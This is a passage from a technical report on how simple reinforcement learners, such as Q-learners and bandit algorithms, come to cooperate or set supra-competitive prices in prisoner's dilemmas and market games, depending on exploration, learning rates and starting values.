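Just below the threshold, the agents still prefer cooperation a little over half the time and earn about 2.8. Just above it, they always prefer defection and earn about 2.53. More exploration lowers the payoff of agents that have learned to cooperate. It raises the payoff of agents that have learned to defect, because their random cooperation adds to the common pool.

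Banchio and Mantegazza compared the theory with simulated Q-learners at ε = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agents ended up mostly defecting only when g was low. At higher g they cooperated, with irregular but recurrent lapses. The researchers measured how often cooperation was the preferred action in rounds 80,001 to 100,000. The formula's predictions for this share were 86 percent for g = 1.2, 95 percent for g = 1.4 and 99 percent for g = 1.8, which matched the simulations reasonably well. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the remaining difference to simulated agents getting out of step, which the formula rules out.

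### Starting values

Below the threshold there are two rest points, and the starting values determine which one the agents reach. Suppose that with g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1 both agents start by valuing cooperation at 15 and defection at 10. The value of cooperation climbs towards 35, the value of defection catches up only near the cooperative rest point, and the agents stay there. If they instead start by valuing cooperation at 10 and defection at 15, the value of defection climbs to 20.9, the value of cooperation never overtakes it, and the agents keep defecting.

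The simulations could not show this dependence, because Banchio and Mantegazza gave all their agents optimistic starting values, above 36, the value of permanent joint cooperation at g = 1.8. In the equations for this case, all such starting values lead to cooperation. The simulations therefore support the account of how cooperation persists, but they don't show how often agents with low starting values would reach cooperation.

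Real learners can also leave joint defection by luck. *Learned Collusion* (2023), which studies similar Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma, points out that both agents must try cooperation in the same round. At ε = 0.1 this happens about once in 400 rounds. With g = 1.8 and a learning rate of 0.05, one such round raises each agent's value for cooperation by about 0.09, less than half of the 0.2 gap between it and the value for defection. Frequent experiments and a high learning rate make an escape more likely, but according to *Learned Collusion* they also make cooperation harder to sustain. Exploring somewhat more could therefore increase cooperation among agents that start out defecting, although enough exploration rules cooperation out.

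### Agents that are not in step

The threshold has been proven only for agents that start with identical tables. If the tables differ, the agents' four Q-values can move separately, and Banchio and Mantegazza found that the system is then chaotic. They ran it from two almost identical starting points, and the distance between the paths grew by 20 orders of magnitude. So nobody could predict from a measured starting point which agent will defect in a particular round far in the future.

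The long-run averages are much more regular. In one example, the system spent over 90 percent of its time in a small region where each agent's two values are nearly equal, as at the cooperative rest point. But the full system has no rest point there, so the agents keep cycling even when the learning steps are tiny.

Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, had already found this chaotic cooperation without assuming that the agents start alike. Their prisoner's dilemma pays 3 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection, 4 to a lone defector and 0 to its partner. This is the common-pool game with g = 1.5, with payoffs in different units. At ε = 0.1, their agents averaged payoffs of about 2.75 and 2.45.

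The formula for identical agents would give each of them about 2.85. Falling out of step thus cost both agents something, and it cost one of them more, although the game treats them alike. Wunder and colleagues describe a cycle of four phases:

1. Both agents cooperate until defection becomes attractive to one of them.
2. That agent defects, and both of its partner's Q-values fall.
3. Play alternates between joint cooperation and defection by the first agent alone.
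4. The partner's values have now fallen so low that defecting pays whatever the first agent does. It defects, which brings the first agent's values down.

After that, both usually cooperate again, but the cycle can also end in permanent defection. Permanent defection is certain once both agents prefer defection and their values are low enough. In this game, with no weight on future rewards, that means below about 1.2.

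Wunder and colleagues also examined which other two-player, two-action games allow this. When one player has a dominant action, learning always reaches the Nash equilibrium unless another outcome is better for both players, in which case the agents can keep returning to that outcome. Wunder and colleagues found the same effect in a game whose only equilibrium requires both players to randomise. The agents never settled, and their payoffs averaged around 2 and 1.2, compared with 1.5 and 1 at the equilibrium.

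In the larger game that Banchio and Mantegazza simulated, two advertisers each chose which of three keywords to bid on. Bidding on all three was the dominant strategy, and more than half of the 50 runs converged to it. In 18 runs, each advertiser learned to avoid the keyword most valuable to the other, which raised their expected payoffs from 0.3 to 0.6 a round.

### Why the learning rate matters

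Wunder and colleagues found that the agents stay in joint cooperation for a time proportional to 1/ε. As ε approaches zero, they therefore cooperate almost all the time, unless learning ends in permanent defection. This appears to contradict Waltman and Kaymak's (2006) proof, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, that epsilon-greedy agents without memory in their model always end up defecting as ε approaches zero, whatever the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

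Wunder and colleagues let the learning rate approach zero, while Waltman and Kaymak set it to 1, so that each reward replaces the previous estimate. A single experiment with defection then ends cooperation. The experimenter earns the highest payoff and switches to defection, its partner is exploited and also switches, and within three rounds each agent has cooperated once against a defector and recorded the lowest payoff for cooperating. Neither agent still has an old, high estimate of cooperation that would lead it back. They can return only if both cooperate by chance in the same round, and as ε shrinks, this becomes far less likely than the single experiment that ends cooperation.

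Waltman and Kaymak then simulated lower learning rates, with an ε that started at 1 and faded over 500,000 rounds. One of their games is the common-pool game with g = 1.8, with payoffs in different units. In that game, both agents were cooperating at the end of 48 of the 50 runs when the learning rate was 0.05. The number fell to 30 at 0.2, one at 0.5 and none at 1. In two games where joint cooperation was worth less relative to joint defection, no run ended in cooperation at any learning rate. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) derives an exact condition on the learning rate and payoffs that determines whether agents cooperate or defect as experimentation disappears.

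### Learning about all actions at the same pace

Spontaneous coupling needs one estimate to go stale while the other changes. Suppose that after each round the agent also works out what its other action would have earned against the same move by the partner, and updates both Q-values. Both updates contain the same term for future rewards, and the reward for defecting is always 2 − g higher. The lead of defection over cooperation, L = Q_D − Q_C, therefore changes by

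L ← (1 − α) L + α (2 − g)

whatever the partner does. It approaches 2 − g, which is positive. With g = 1.8 and a learning rate of 0.05, defection overtakes cooperation after 77 rounds even if it starts 10 behind.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove a more general version. An agent that learns about all its actions at the same pace learns the dominant strategy in any game with a dominant-strategy equilibrium, as long as all players keep trying every action. The result holds for any number of opponents, even if they use other algorithms. Cooperation can thus disappear without any increase in ε if the agent gets better information about the actions it didn't take. Agents that average all their past rewards give more weight to each observation of a rarely tried action, which also makes the pace of learning more even across actions.

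An ordinary Q-learner observes only its own reward, so information about what other actions would have earned has to come from someone else. In an auction, the organiser can supply it. Banchio and Mantegazza note that Google tells bidders the minimum winning bid after each of its display advertising auctions, which lets a program calculate what other bids would have earned.

### A test with changing partners

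If coupling sustains high payoffs, those payoffs should depend on the same two learners meeting repeatedly. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested this in a simulated market with four agents in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*. Some agents always faced the same rival, while others got a new random pairing after each episode. The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the monopoly level.

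With ordinary Q-learners, fixed pairs scored about 0.31 higher on average, and they scored higher in all 25 sets of runs that the researchers added to replicate the result. In another version, each Q-learner had a language model attached that had little influence on prices. Fixed pairs also earned more in that version when the agents could not see their rivals' prices, so learned punishment cannot explain that difference.

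When the agents updated their estimates for all prices in every round, keeping the same partner no longer raised profits but lowered them slightly, by about 0.04. The theory predicts that the benefit will vanish, but it also predicts nearly competitive prices, which did not occur. Exploration faded in the main experiments. When the researchers kept some of it permanently, the advantage of fixed pairs fell from 0.36 to 0.26 in a smaller set of runs, as coupling would suggest, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

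Arslan and colleagues fixed their predictions about coupling before running these tests. About half were right about the direction of the effect, and only one passed the stricter test based on uncertainty ranges. They also checked whether partners' Q-values had become similar. With hidden prices, the correlation was 0.036 between partners and 0.017 between agents that had never met, so about half of the similarity between partners did not come from meeting. An agent with several rivals may also just learn the best response to their average behaviour, which is more competitive. This would explain much of the evidence without coupling.

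## Exploration that persists, fades or is not random

Constant random exploration does not make every kind of memoryless learner cooperate. Douglas and colleagues studied bandit learners, which value an action at the average of all the rewards it has brought them and ignore the future. Two such agents settle on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if, from some round on, both always value it above defection. With a constant ε they never do, with a fading ε they sometimes do, and if both follow the same deterministic rule they always do. Douglas and colleagues call settling on cooperation "collusion", although these agents cannot see each other's actions and so cannot punish defection.

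### Matched rounds

An agent's average payoff from cooperating depends on how often its partner cooperated in the same rounds. As with coupled Q-learners, cooperation looks better only if the partner cooperates more often when the agent cooperates than when it defects, by a margin of more than (2 − g)/g, or one-ninth at g = 1.8. If the two agents' actions are uncorrelated, the margin is zero and defection looks better in any prisoner's dilemma.

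A constant ε does not correlate the agents' actions while both prefer cooperation, because they experiment independently. That phase cannot last for ever, because each agent's average payoff would eventually be higher for defection. Douglas and colleagues extend the result to all pairs of agents that keep trying every action with at least some minimum probability, provided that their action probabilities settle down. They show that the result can fail otherwise, using an example in which both agents cooperate with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd rounds. Each draw is independent, but the actions are correlated across rounds because the two probabilities rise and fall together. The other agent is about 0.31 more likely to cooperate when an agent cooperates than when it defects, so at g = 1.8 both agents conclude that cooperation is better.

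With a fading ε, the correlation comes from the schedule itself. Douglas and colleagues started ε at 1, multiplied it by a constant slightly below 1 after every round, and ran 30 trials of 10,000 rounds for each combination of payoffs at each of three decay speeds. Cooperation was likely where joint cooperation had a much higher payoff than joint defection. In the common-pool game, the boundary they found corresponds to (2 − g)/g = 1/4, or g = 1.6.

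At first the agents choose almost at random and learn that defection yields more. As exploration fades, they increasingly defect together, and their average payoff from defection falls towards 2. Their average for cooperation comes from a limited number of early attempts, when the partner still cooperated at random quite often. If ε falls slowly, about a quarter of those attempts meet a cooperating partner, which makes the average 1.25g. At g = 1.8 this is 2.25, which is more than defection's 2, so both agents switch to cooperation, and by then they explore too little to discover their mistake. Early competition can thus lead to later cooperation, so early behaviour is a poor guide for anyone monitoring such agents.

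Fading more slowly does not prevent this and only makes the boundary between the two outcomes sharper. Under explore-then-commit, however, more exploration makes cooperation less likely. Douglas and colleagues prove that the chance of both agents committing to cooperation shrinks exponentially with the length of the random phase. Their approximate formula implies that, at g = 1.8, about 110 additional rounds halve it. After learning to defect, an agent with a fading ε keeps updating and learns that joint defection yields low rewards, whereas an agent that has committed to defection no longer changes its choice.

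### Rules without randomness

Two identical deterministic agents start with empty records and follow the same rule, so they choose the same action in the first round. They then receive the same reward, which keeps their records identical, so they choose the same action in every later round too. Each agent therefore only ever records the payoff of joint cooperation for cooperating and the payoff of joint defection for defecting. The first is higher in any prisoner's dilemma, so once the agents have tried both actions, they prefer cooperation from then on.

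Confidence-bound learners may break ties at random, so they can start with different actions. Douglas and colleagues show that this does not preserve competition if the two agents share the same settings. When their first actions differ, each agent tries its other action in the second round, because an untried action has an infinite score. Each has then cooperated once against a defector and defected once against a cooperator, so their records are identical and they choose the same action from the third round on. Joint defection lowers their average payoff for defection and joint cooperation raises their average for cooperation, until the average for cooperation remains higher.

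This requires the agents to try cooperation again after their bad first experience. The bonus in this version is √(2 ln(1/d)/n(a)), where n(a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a, and d is a constant between 0 and 1. A smaller d gives more exploration. Unlike the bonus in the common version, this one does not grow while an action goes unused. With payoffs scaled so that a lone cooperator gets 0, a lone defector gets 1 and joint defection gives each agent γ, the agents are certain to reach cooperation if d < exp(−γ²/2). Any d below 0.6 meets this condition in every prisoner's dilemma.

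When the settings differ, the agents are no longer synchronized and the result becomes hard to predict. In 73,000 simulated games with random payoffs and a different d for each agent, 41.3 percent ended in cooperation. Each game's parameters fully determined its outcome, but tiny changes in them could reverse it. In another 71,000 games, the agents had the same d but one started up to 99 rounds before the other. Of these, 37.7 percent ended in cooperation, and the length of the head start hardly mattered.

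In 2021, Hansen, Misra and Pai simulated a market in which two sellers faced linear demand and set prices by a variant of the confidence-bound rule. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), the sellers' price experiments were sometimes correlated, and prices then ended above the Nash equilibrium.

A small example shows why correlation has this effect. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 1 − p + 0.5q units, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. In the Nash equilibrium, both charge about 0.67. But if they always try the same prices in the same rounds, each sees its sales fall by only half a unit when it raises its price by one. Each concludes that it sells 1 − 0.5p units and charges 1, the price a single owner of both firms would charge.

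Noise can break the pattern, because it gives the two sellers different records. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, the finding of Hansen, Misra and Pai holds when the noise in rewards is sufficiently small. Douglas and colleagues found a similar effect when they let bandits choose among 100 prices between 0 and 10, in a market with a Nash price of 3. Identical confidence-bound sellers learned to charge the maximum without noise, but with noise they generally charged less than explore-then-commit sellers. Sellers with a constant ε stayed near the Nash price, and those with a fading ε tended to end above it.

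Correlation can also arise after the experiments are over. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that first estimate a model from their data and then set the price that looks best. Although the sellers explore independently, their prices become correlated while they act on their estimates, and this raises prices above the competitive level.

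### Averaging and spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners cooperate most of the time at a constant ε, through a mechanism they call spontaneous coupling. Douglas and colleagues' result for bandits seems to contradict this, partly because of how they define settling on cooperation. At g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, coupled Q-learners prefer cooperation about 99 percent of the time but keep lapsing, so by that definition they never settle on it either. But Douglas and colleagues also argue that their bandits end up preferring defection, as the constant-ε bandits they simulated for 10,000 rounds did.

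The rest of the explanation is probably that bandits average all their past rewards. This is an inference from the two update rules, and neither paper tests it. A Q-learner gives every new reward the same weight α, whereas a bandit gives it the weight 1/n(a), where n(a) is the number of times it has taken action a. If the bandit has taken an action in a share f of t rounds, then n(a) = ft, and it adjusts that action's estimate at an average pace of f × 1/(ft) = 1/t per round, which does not depend on f. As long as the bandit's preference is stable, it therefore learns about both actions at the same pace, and Banchio and Mantegazza proved that learners with this property end up with the dominant action.

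The equality breaks down when the preference changes. After 10,000 rounds of preferring cooperation at ε = 0.1, a bandit has cooperated about 9,500 times and defected about 500 times. If it then starts to prefer defection, it updates its estimate for defection about 360 times as fast as its estimate for cooperation. For the Q-learner, the ratio is only 19. Averaging therefore does not always produce equal learning rates, and the theorem about equal pace does not settle the question.

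Averaging does disrupt an earlier step of the cycle. When one Q-learner starts to defect, its partner's estimate for cooperation collapses and the partner soon defects too. A bandit partner still prefers cooperation at that point, so its two estimates fall together. Suppose both stand at 3.5 after 10,000 rounds, with g = 1.8. After another 1,000 rounds of cooperating with a defector, the estimates would be about 3.35 for cooperation and 3.37 for defection. A bandit that started with a lead of 0.02 for cooperation would therefore take about 1,000 rounds to switch to defection. For a Q-learner with α = 0.05 and no weight on the future, one such round lowers the estimate for cooperation by 0.085 and leaves the other unchanged. While the bandit keeps cooperating, its partner learns to exploit it, and the two stop changing phase together.

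This would also fill a gap in the argument that constant-ε bandits end up defecting. Douglas and colleagues calculate where the averages would go if each combination of preferences lasted, and this shows that joint cooperation cannot be permanent. Their calculation does not by itself rule out agents switching back and forth forever.

### Counting mistakes

Another body of theory studies exploration that is very rare but never stops. At any fixed positive exploration rate, the agents can eventually reach any state from any other, and in the long run they spend a fixed share of their time in each. An outcome is stochastically stable if its share stays positive as the exploration rate shrinks to zero. In this definition, time goes to infinity before the exploration rate shrinks. A schedule that fades exploration within a single run effectively reverses this order, and can leave agents stuck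 at an outcome that is not stochastically stable.

Theorists find the stable outcomes by counting the mistakes needed to leave each one, where a mistake is a random choice that departs from the best-looking action. Suppose 100 players play the stag hunt, each with a random partner every round. Each player usually chooses the best reply to what the whole group did in the last round, but occasionally picks an action at random. Stag and hare give equal payoffs when 75 players hunt stag. If everyone hunts hare, about 75 players must hunt stag by mistake in the same round before the others have reason to follow. If everyone hunts stag, 26 mistakes are enough, because hare is the better choice when only 74 players hunt stag.

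If each mistake has a small probability of order ε, the group leaves hare with a probability of order ε⁷⁵ and stag with a probability of order ε²⁶. As ε shrinks, the chance of leaving hare becomes negligible compared with the chance of leaving stag, so the group spends almost all its time at hare. Rare uniform mistakes thus select the risk-dominant equilibrium, which softmax learners also reach when they cool slowly from nearly random play.

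Bergin and Lipman objected in the 1990s that this depends on mistakes being equally likely in every state. If the probability of a mistake can vary with the state, a theorist can make a different equilibrium stable by choosing suitable rates. Suppose players make mistakes with probability ε when everyone hunts hare but only ε⁴ when everyone hunts stag, perhaps because they are more careful when they have more to lose. The probability of leaving hare is still of order ε⁷⁵, but the probability of leaving stag is now of order ε¹⁰⁴, so stag becomes the stable outcome. Any exponent above about 2.9, in place of the 4, would reverse the selection. So the claim that rare exploration favours the safer equilibrium needs an argument about who explores when.

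### Why theorems on vanishing exploration disagree

Dolgopolov studies Q-learners that have no memory and put no weight on the future. If they use epsilon-greedy exploration in the prisoner's dilemma, only defection is stochastically stable, whatever the payoffs and the learning rate. One agent's experiment with defection is enough to start the agents on a path away from joint cooperation, but leaving the most secure state of joint defection requires both agents to try cooperation in the same round. With epsilon-greedy exploration, two simultaneous experiments are always much rarer than one.

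Under softmax, agents try an action less often the worse it looks. An action whose Q-value is lower by a gap G has a probability of roughly exp(−G/T), so differences in the gap matter more as the temperature T falls. With g = 1.8, the most secure defecting agents value defection at 2 and cooperation at 1.8, a gap of only 0.2. Cooperating agents value cooperation at 3.6 and defection at as little as 2, a gap of up to 1.6. At T = 0.1, a cooperating agent with the 1.6 gap tries defection about once in nine million rounds, while two defecting agents both try cooperation in more than one round in a hundred.

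One joint attempt may not be enough to change the agents' preferences, and this is where the learning rate enters. For two identical agents, Dolgopolov's condition for cooperation is

2 Σ (P − qₖ) < R − P

where R is the payoff of joint cooperation, P that of joint defection, and qₖ the value of cooperation before the k-th joint attempt. The sum runs over the attempts that the agents need before cooperation looks at least as good as defection. At g = 1.8 the right side is 1.6. With a learning rate of at least one-ninth, a single attempt is enough, the left side is 0.4, and the agents cooperate in the long run. With a learning rate of 0.05 they need three attempts and the left side rises to about 0.67. With 0.01 they need twelve, the left side is 2.5, and they defect. The switch occurs at a learning rate of about 0.016.

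Fast learning therefore helps cooperation here, whereas slow learning helped in Waltman and Kaymak's simulations, in which exploration faded out. Those simulations lasted a limited time, and their agents could keep cooperating because no brief run of bad luck undid what they had learned. Dolgopolov's agents have unlimited time, so cooperation depends on how easily they return to it compared with how easily they lose it.

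Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, extend the epsilon-greedy result to a class of games with many actions, including price competition, and to agents that value future rewards. They prove that only the strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who deviates alone does worse, is stochastically stable. In their pricing game, every seller charges the lowest price in this equilibrium. A seller that raises its price alone sells nothing and has no reason to do so again, so leaving the equilibrium takes at least two experiments. A chain of single experiments can reach it from any other resting point. Xu and Zhao exclude softmax because it makes moves from collusion to competition less likely than moves in the other direction.

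Their theorem does not apply to the stag hunt. It requires that whenever all players choose the same action, other than the lowest, a player could do at least as well by switching alone to some lower action. Against a stag hunter, hare, the lower action, pays 3 and stag pays 4, so the condition fails. The stag hunt also has two strict equilibria, so a rule that admits only strict equilibria would not determine which one the agents reach.

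Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, get the opposite result from the mistake count with the same stag hunt payoffs. Their players hold beliefs about each other's strategies and play a softmax reply to those beliefs for many rounds. From time to time they test the beliefs against what they observed. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes may still draw a new one, with a probability that falls as the player's expected payoff rises. In the simplest version this probability is ξᵁ, where U is the payoff and ξ is a small number. With ξ = 0.1, a player explores after one test in 1,000 at the hare equilibrium and after one in 10,000 at the stag equilibrium.

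Yang and Wu also assume that a single player can always adopt a belief, and hence a strategy, that makes everyone else's beliefs fail their tests. One explorer is then enough to upset any equilibrium, so stability depends on how soon somebody explores, and stag's smaller basin of attraction no longer matters. The least satisfied player is the most likely to explore, so the stable outcomes are the approximate equilibria that give this player the highest payoff, which in the stag hunt means stag.

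One player can also use the rule to influence which equilibrium is selected. In a Battle of the Sexes where the players earn 2 and 1 at one equilibrium and 1 and 2 at the other, both equilibria are stable if the players explore in the same way. If the second player computes its exploration probability as though its payoff were 0.1 lower, it becomes the quickest to leave the equilibrium that pays it 1, and only the equilibrium that pays it 2 remains stable.

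Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, apply this approach to repeated Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. The repeated game has an equilibrium in which firms produce their one-round equilibrium quantities every time, and others in which they restrict output and punish any firm that does not. Because exploration favours outcomes with the highest minimum payoff, every stochastically stable outcome gives each firm more than the least profitable firm earns in the one-round equilibrium. If firms are identical and some equal division of output maximises joint profit, their combined profit can come arbitrarily close to a monopolist's. The theorem requires patient firms, a long enough memory, accurate signals of what rivals produced, and suitably chosen learning parameters.

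Unlike the bandits of Douglas and colleagues, these firms can collude in the narrow sense. In their proof, Wang and Wu construct an equilibrium in which firms respond to a detected deviation by playing the one-round equilibrium for a fixed number of rounds. But the firms are far more sophisticated than independent learners. They know how profits depend on everyone's output, model their rivals' strategies, and coordinate when to test their beliefs and restart the game. The number of histories they must consider grows exponentially with the length of their memory. Ten possible signals and a memory of five rounds give 100,000 full histories.

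The disagreements come down to how often agents explore in each state and how many of them must explore at once to upset it.

| Result | When exploration is rarer | What it takes to leave an outcome | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake count in the stag hunt | Never | 75 mistakes for hare, 26 for stag | Hare |
| Dolgopolov, epsilon-greedy | Never | Two joint experiments for secure defection, one for cooperation | Defection |
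| Dolgopolov, softmax | When the other action looks much worse | Depends on payoff gaps and learning rate | Either |
| Xu and Zhao | Never | At least two experiments for the lowest price, one for others | Lowest price |
| Yang and Wu | When the player earns more | One explorer | Stag |
| Wang and Wu | When the firm earns more | One explorer | Collusion, under the stated conditions |

### How long the long run is

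Stochastic stability describes behavior over an infinite run, and reaching the stable outcome can take longer than any practical run. In the stag hunt with 100 players and ε = 0.1, each stag hunter picks hare by mistake in 5 percent of rounds. At least 26 of them do so in the same round about once in 370 billion rounds. A group that starts with stag will therefore keep hunting stag for as long as anyone is likely to watch, even though hare is the stable outcome. Smaller values of ε bring the long-run shares closer to the theory but lengthen the time needed to reach them.

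Xu and Zhao ran into this problem when they tested their theorem on two sellers choosing among ten prices from 0.1 to 1 and exploring at a tiny constant rate. Runs were long enough for each seller to explore at least 10,000 times on average. When the discount factor was below about 0.75, prices ended near the lowest level, as the theorem predicts. Above 0.8 they averaged more than 0.55, although the theorem holds for those discount factors too. Xu and Zhao attribute the high prices to slow learning. Each time a patient seller tries a low price, it adds its best estimate of future profits to what it has just earned, which inflates the value of that price. Undercutting the rival then earns too little to sustain that value, so the seller abandons the low price. If both sellers happen to move to the same high price, they can stay there for a very long time.

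## Learners that remember the last round, and optimistic starting values

Most of the learners described so far cannot react to their partner's last action, but an agent that remembers the last round can. In the prisoner's dilemma, it distinguishes four states, one for each combination of its own last action and its partner's, so its table holds eight Q-values instead of two. Its strategy is the action it prefers in each state, so there are 16 possible strategies. Some of these strategies punish defection, so these agents can collude in the narrow sense, just as pricing programs with this kind of memory can learn to punish price cuts.

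### Which strategies can last

Five of the 16 strategies matter here. The table gives the action that each prescribes after every possible last round.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the partner cooperated | Only the agent cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Pavlov | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
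| Lose-shift | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

Pavlov's other name is win-stay, lose-shift. The agent repeats its last action if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected.

A strategy is self-consistent if two agents can both use it, estimate its consequences correctly, and still prefer the action it prescribes in every state. Bertrand and colleagues explain that the only self-consistent symmetric strategies are always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov, and that the last two are self-consistent only if the agents care enough about the future and explore little.

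Tit-for-tat fails because a partner who uses it will cooperate next whenever the agent has just cooperated, whatever the partner itself did. The agent therefore faces the same choice after joint cooperation as after cooperating alone, and it cannot correctly prefer cooperation in one case and defection in the other. Lose-shift fails because an agent that defects when it should cooperate gains 2 − g and loses nothing later, since both agents will defect in the next round either way.

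Grim trigger passes the test but sustains little cooperation when agents explore. With one round of memory, its punishment is not quite permanent, because two agents return to cooperation if both happen to cooperate in the same round. At ε = 0.1, this happens about once in 400 rounds, while an accidental defection ends joint cooperation about once in ten. Two grim-trigger agents therefore cooperate jointly in only 2.5 percent of rounds. Two Pavlov agents do so in about 82 percent, because after an accidental defection they both defect for one round and then return to cooperation.

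### The condition for Pavlov

Suppose two Pavlov agents have just cooperated. If one now defects, it gains 2 − g at once. In the next round both agents defect, which costs it 2(g − 1). After that they cooperate again as if nothing had happened. Cooperation is the better choice if

2 − g < δ × 2(g − 1)

With g = 1.8, Pavlov is right to cooperate after joint cooperation if the discount factor δ exceeds 0.2/1.6, or 0.125. The same condition applies after joint defection, because the partner is again about to cooperate. After a round in which only one agent cooperated, the partner is about to defect. Pavlov then defects, which is right at any discount factor because it gives a higher payoff immediately and restores cooperation in the following round.

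Exploration weakens the punishment in two ways. An agent that defects is no longer certain to bring on a round of punishment, and one that cooperates is no longer certain to avoid it, because the partner may act at random. This reduces the effect of the agent's choice on the next round by a factor of 1 − ε. The punishment itself is also milder, since agents sometimes cooperate when they should punish and defect when they should cooperate. The average loss shrinks from 2(g − 1) to 2(g − 1)(1 − ε). Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, derive a general condition that takes this form in the common-pool game:

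δ > (2 − g) / [ 2(g − 1)(1 − ε)² ]

With g = 1.8, the lowest discount factor at which Pavlov is an equilibrium rises from 0.125 without exploration to 0.15 at ε = 0.1 and 0.5 at ε = 0.5. Above about ε = 0.65, Pavlov is not an equilibrium at any discount factor below 1. The formula applies to agents that account for their own future exploration when estimating values. Ordinary Q-learners estimate values as if they would always take the greedy action from the next round on, and they need a slightly higher discount factor, about 0.57 at ε = 0.5.

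Grim trigger also stops being an equilibrium when agents are too patient. It requires both agents to keep defecting once they are both defecting, but a very patient agent would rather keep cooperating. That agent gives up a little payoff for the chance that its partner will cooperate by accident and start a long run of joint cooperation. By Barfuss and Meylahn's formula, grim trigger is an equilibrium at g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1 only for discount factors between about 0.13 and 0.79. Always defect is an equilibrium at every exploration rate and discount factor.

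### From defection to Pavlov without random exploration

These conditions determine which strategies can last, but not whether agents will find them. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, with the right starting values, two agents that begin by always defecting can reach Pavlov without taking any random actions. The agents learn by self-play, with one shared Q-table controlling both.

At g = 1.8 and δ = 0.6, defecting together forever is worth 5, cooperating together forever is worth 9, and alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth 6.5. The conditions require defection to start with the higher Q-value in every state. The starting value of cooperation must be between 5 and 6.5 after joint defection. After joint cooperation, it must be between 6.5 and 9 and exceed the starting value of defection after joint defection.

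The following example meets these conditions. It uses a learning rate of 0.1, and the agents start in the state of joint defection.

| Moment | Strategy from then on | Cooperate after joint defection | Defect after joint defection | Cooperate after joint cooperation | Defect after joint cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Always defect | 6.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 8.50 |
| After 17 rounds | Lose-shift | 6.00 | 5.999 | 8.00 | 8.50 |
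| After 21 rounds | Pavlov | 6.50 | 5.999 | 8.00 | 7.99 |
| Long run | Pavlov | 6.69 | 5.999 | 9.00 | 7.99 |

At first the agents defect in every round, and the value of doing so falls from 7 towards its true level of 5. After 17 rounds it is below 6, the untested value of cooperation, so the agents cooperate. They still prefer to defect after joint cooperation, so they play lose-shift and alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection. The value of defecting after joint cooperation then falls towards 6.5, and after four more rounds it is below 8, the value of continuing to cooperate. The agents have now reached Pavlov and cooperate in every round, and the value of doing so rises to 9.

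If the agents had valued cooperation after joint defection at less than 5, they would have defected forever. If they had valued cooperation after joint cooperation at less than 6.5, they could have kept alternating. In the simulations that Bertrand and colleagues show, the agents failed to reach Pavlov whenever the starting values broke one of the conditions.

"Optimistic" has a weaker meaning here than in the pricing example that opened this report, where the starting values exceeded anything attainable. The agent's initial estimate for cooperating after joint defection is above the value of permanent defection but below that of permanent cooperation. The agent is optimistic about its own actions, not its partner's goodwill. Unlike a confidence-bound bonus, this optimism does not return once experience has removed it.

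The agents in this proof never test the threat of punishment that makes Pavlov an equilibrium. Because they share a table and do not explore, they always take the same action, so one never defects while the other cooperates. They would both defect after such a round, but only because their starting values favoured defection there. The same is true of two agents with separate but identical starting tables, as long as neither explores.

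Exploration can itself produce suitable starting values. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the agents with completely random play, which teaches them to defect. At g = 1.8 and δ = 0.6, this gives defection a value of 7.25 and cooperation a value of 7.05 in every state. Both are well above 5, the value of constant joint defection, because a random partner cooperates half of the time. These values do not meet all the conditions of the proof, but greedy agents that start from them still reach Pavlov in nine rounds at a learning rate of 0.1. Heavy exploration can therefore leave agents defecting, but with estimates high enough that joint defection yields less than they expect.

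### Self-play with random exploration

Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to agents that explore at random. If the exploration rate and the learning rate α are small enough, agents with suitable starting values reach either Pavlov or lose-shift with a probability as close to 1 as desired. This takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The proof bounds the number of random actions likely to occur along the way. Each can shift a Q-value only by an amount proportional to α, so a few do not push the agents off the path they would follow without exploration.

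This conclusion is weaker than the one for greedy agents. The theorem counts lose-shift as cooperative, although two agents using it cooperate only every other round and earn 2.8 on average at g = 1.8, compared with 3.6 under Pavlov. The theorem also covers only whether the agents reach a cooperative strategy, not how long they keep it while they continue to explore.

To test the prediction, Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate, with g = 1.8, δ = 0.6 and optimistic starting values. Cooperation was more likely when both rates were small. No run ended in cooperation at an exploration rate of 0.2 as the paper defines it, which is ε = 0.4 under the usual definition.

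The paper attributes this failure to Pavlov no longer being self-consistent with so much exploration. But according to the paper's own formula for the Q-values, Pavlov remains self-consistent at these settings up to about ε = 0.51. It is more likely that the random actions kept the agents from reaching Pavlov or from staying there within 2,000 rounds.

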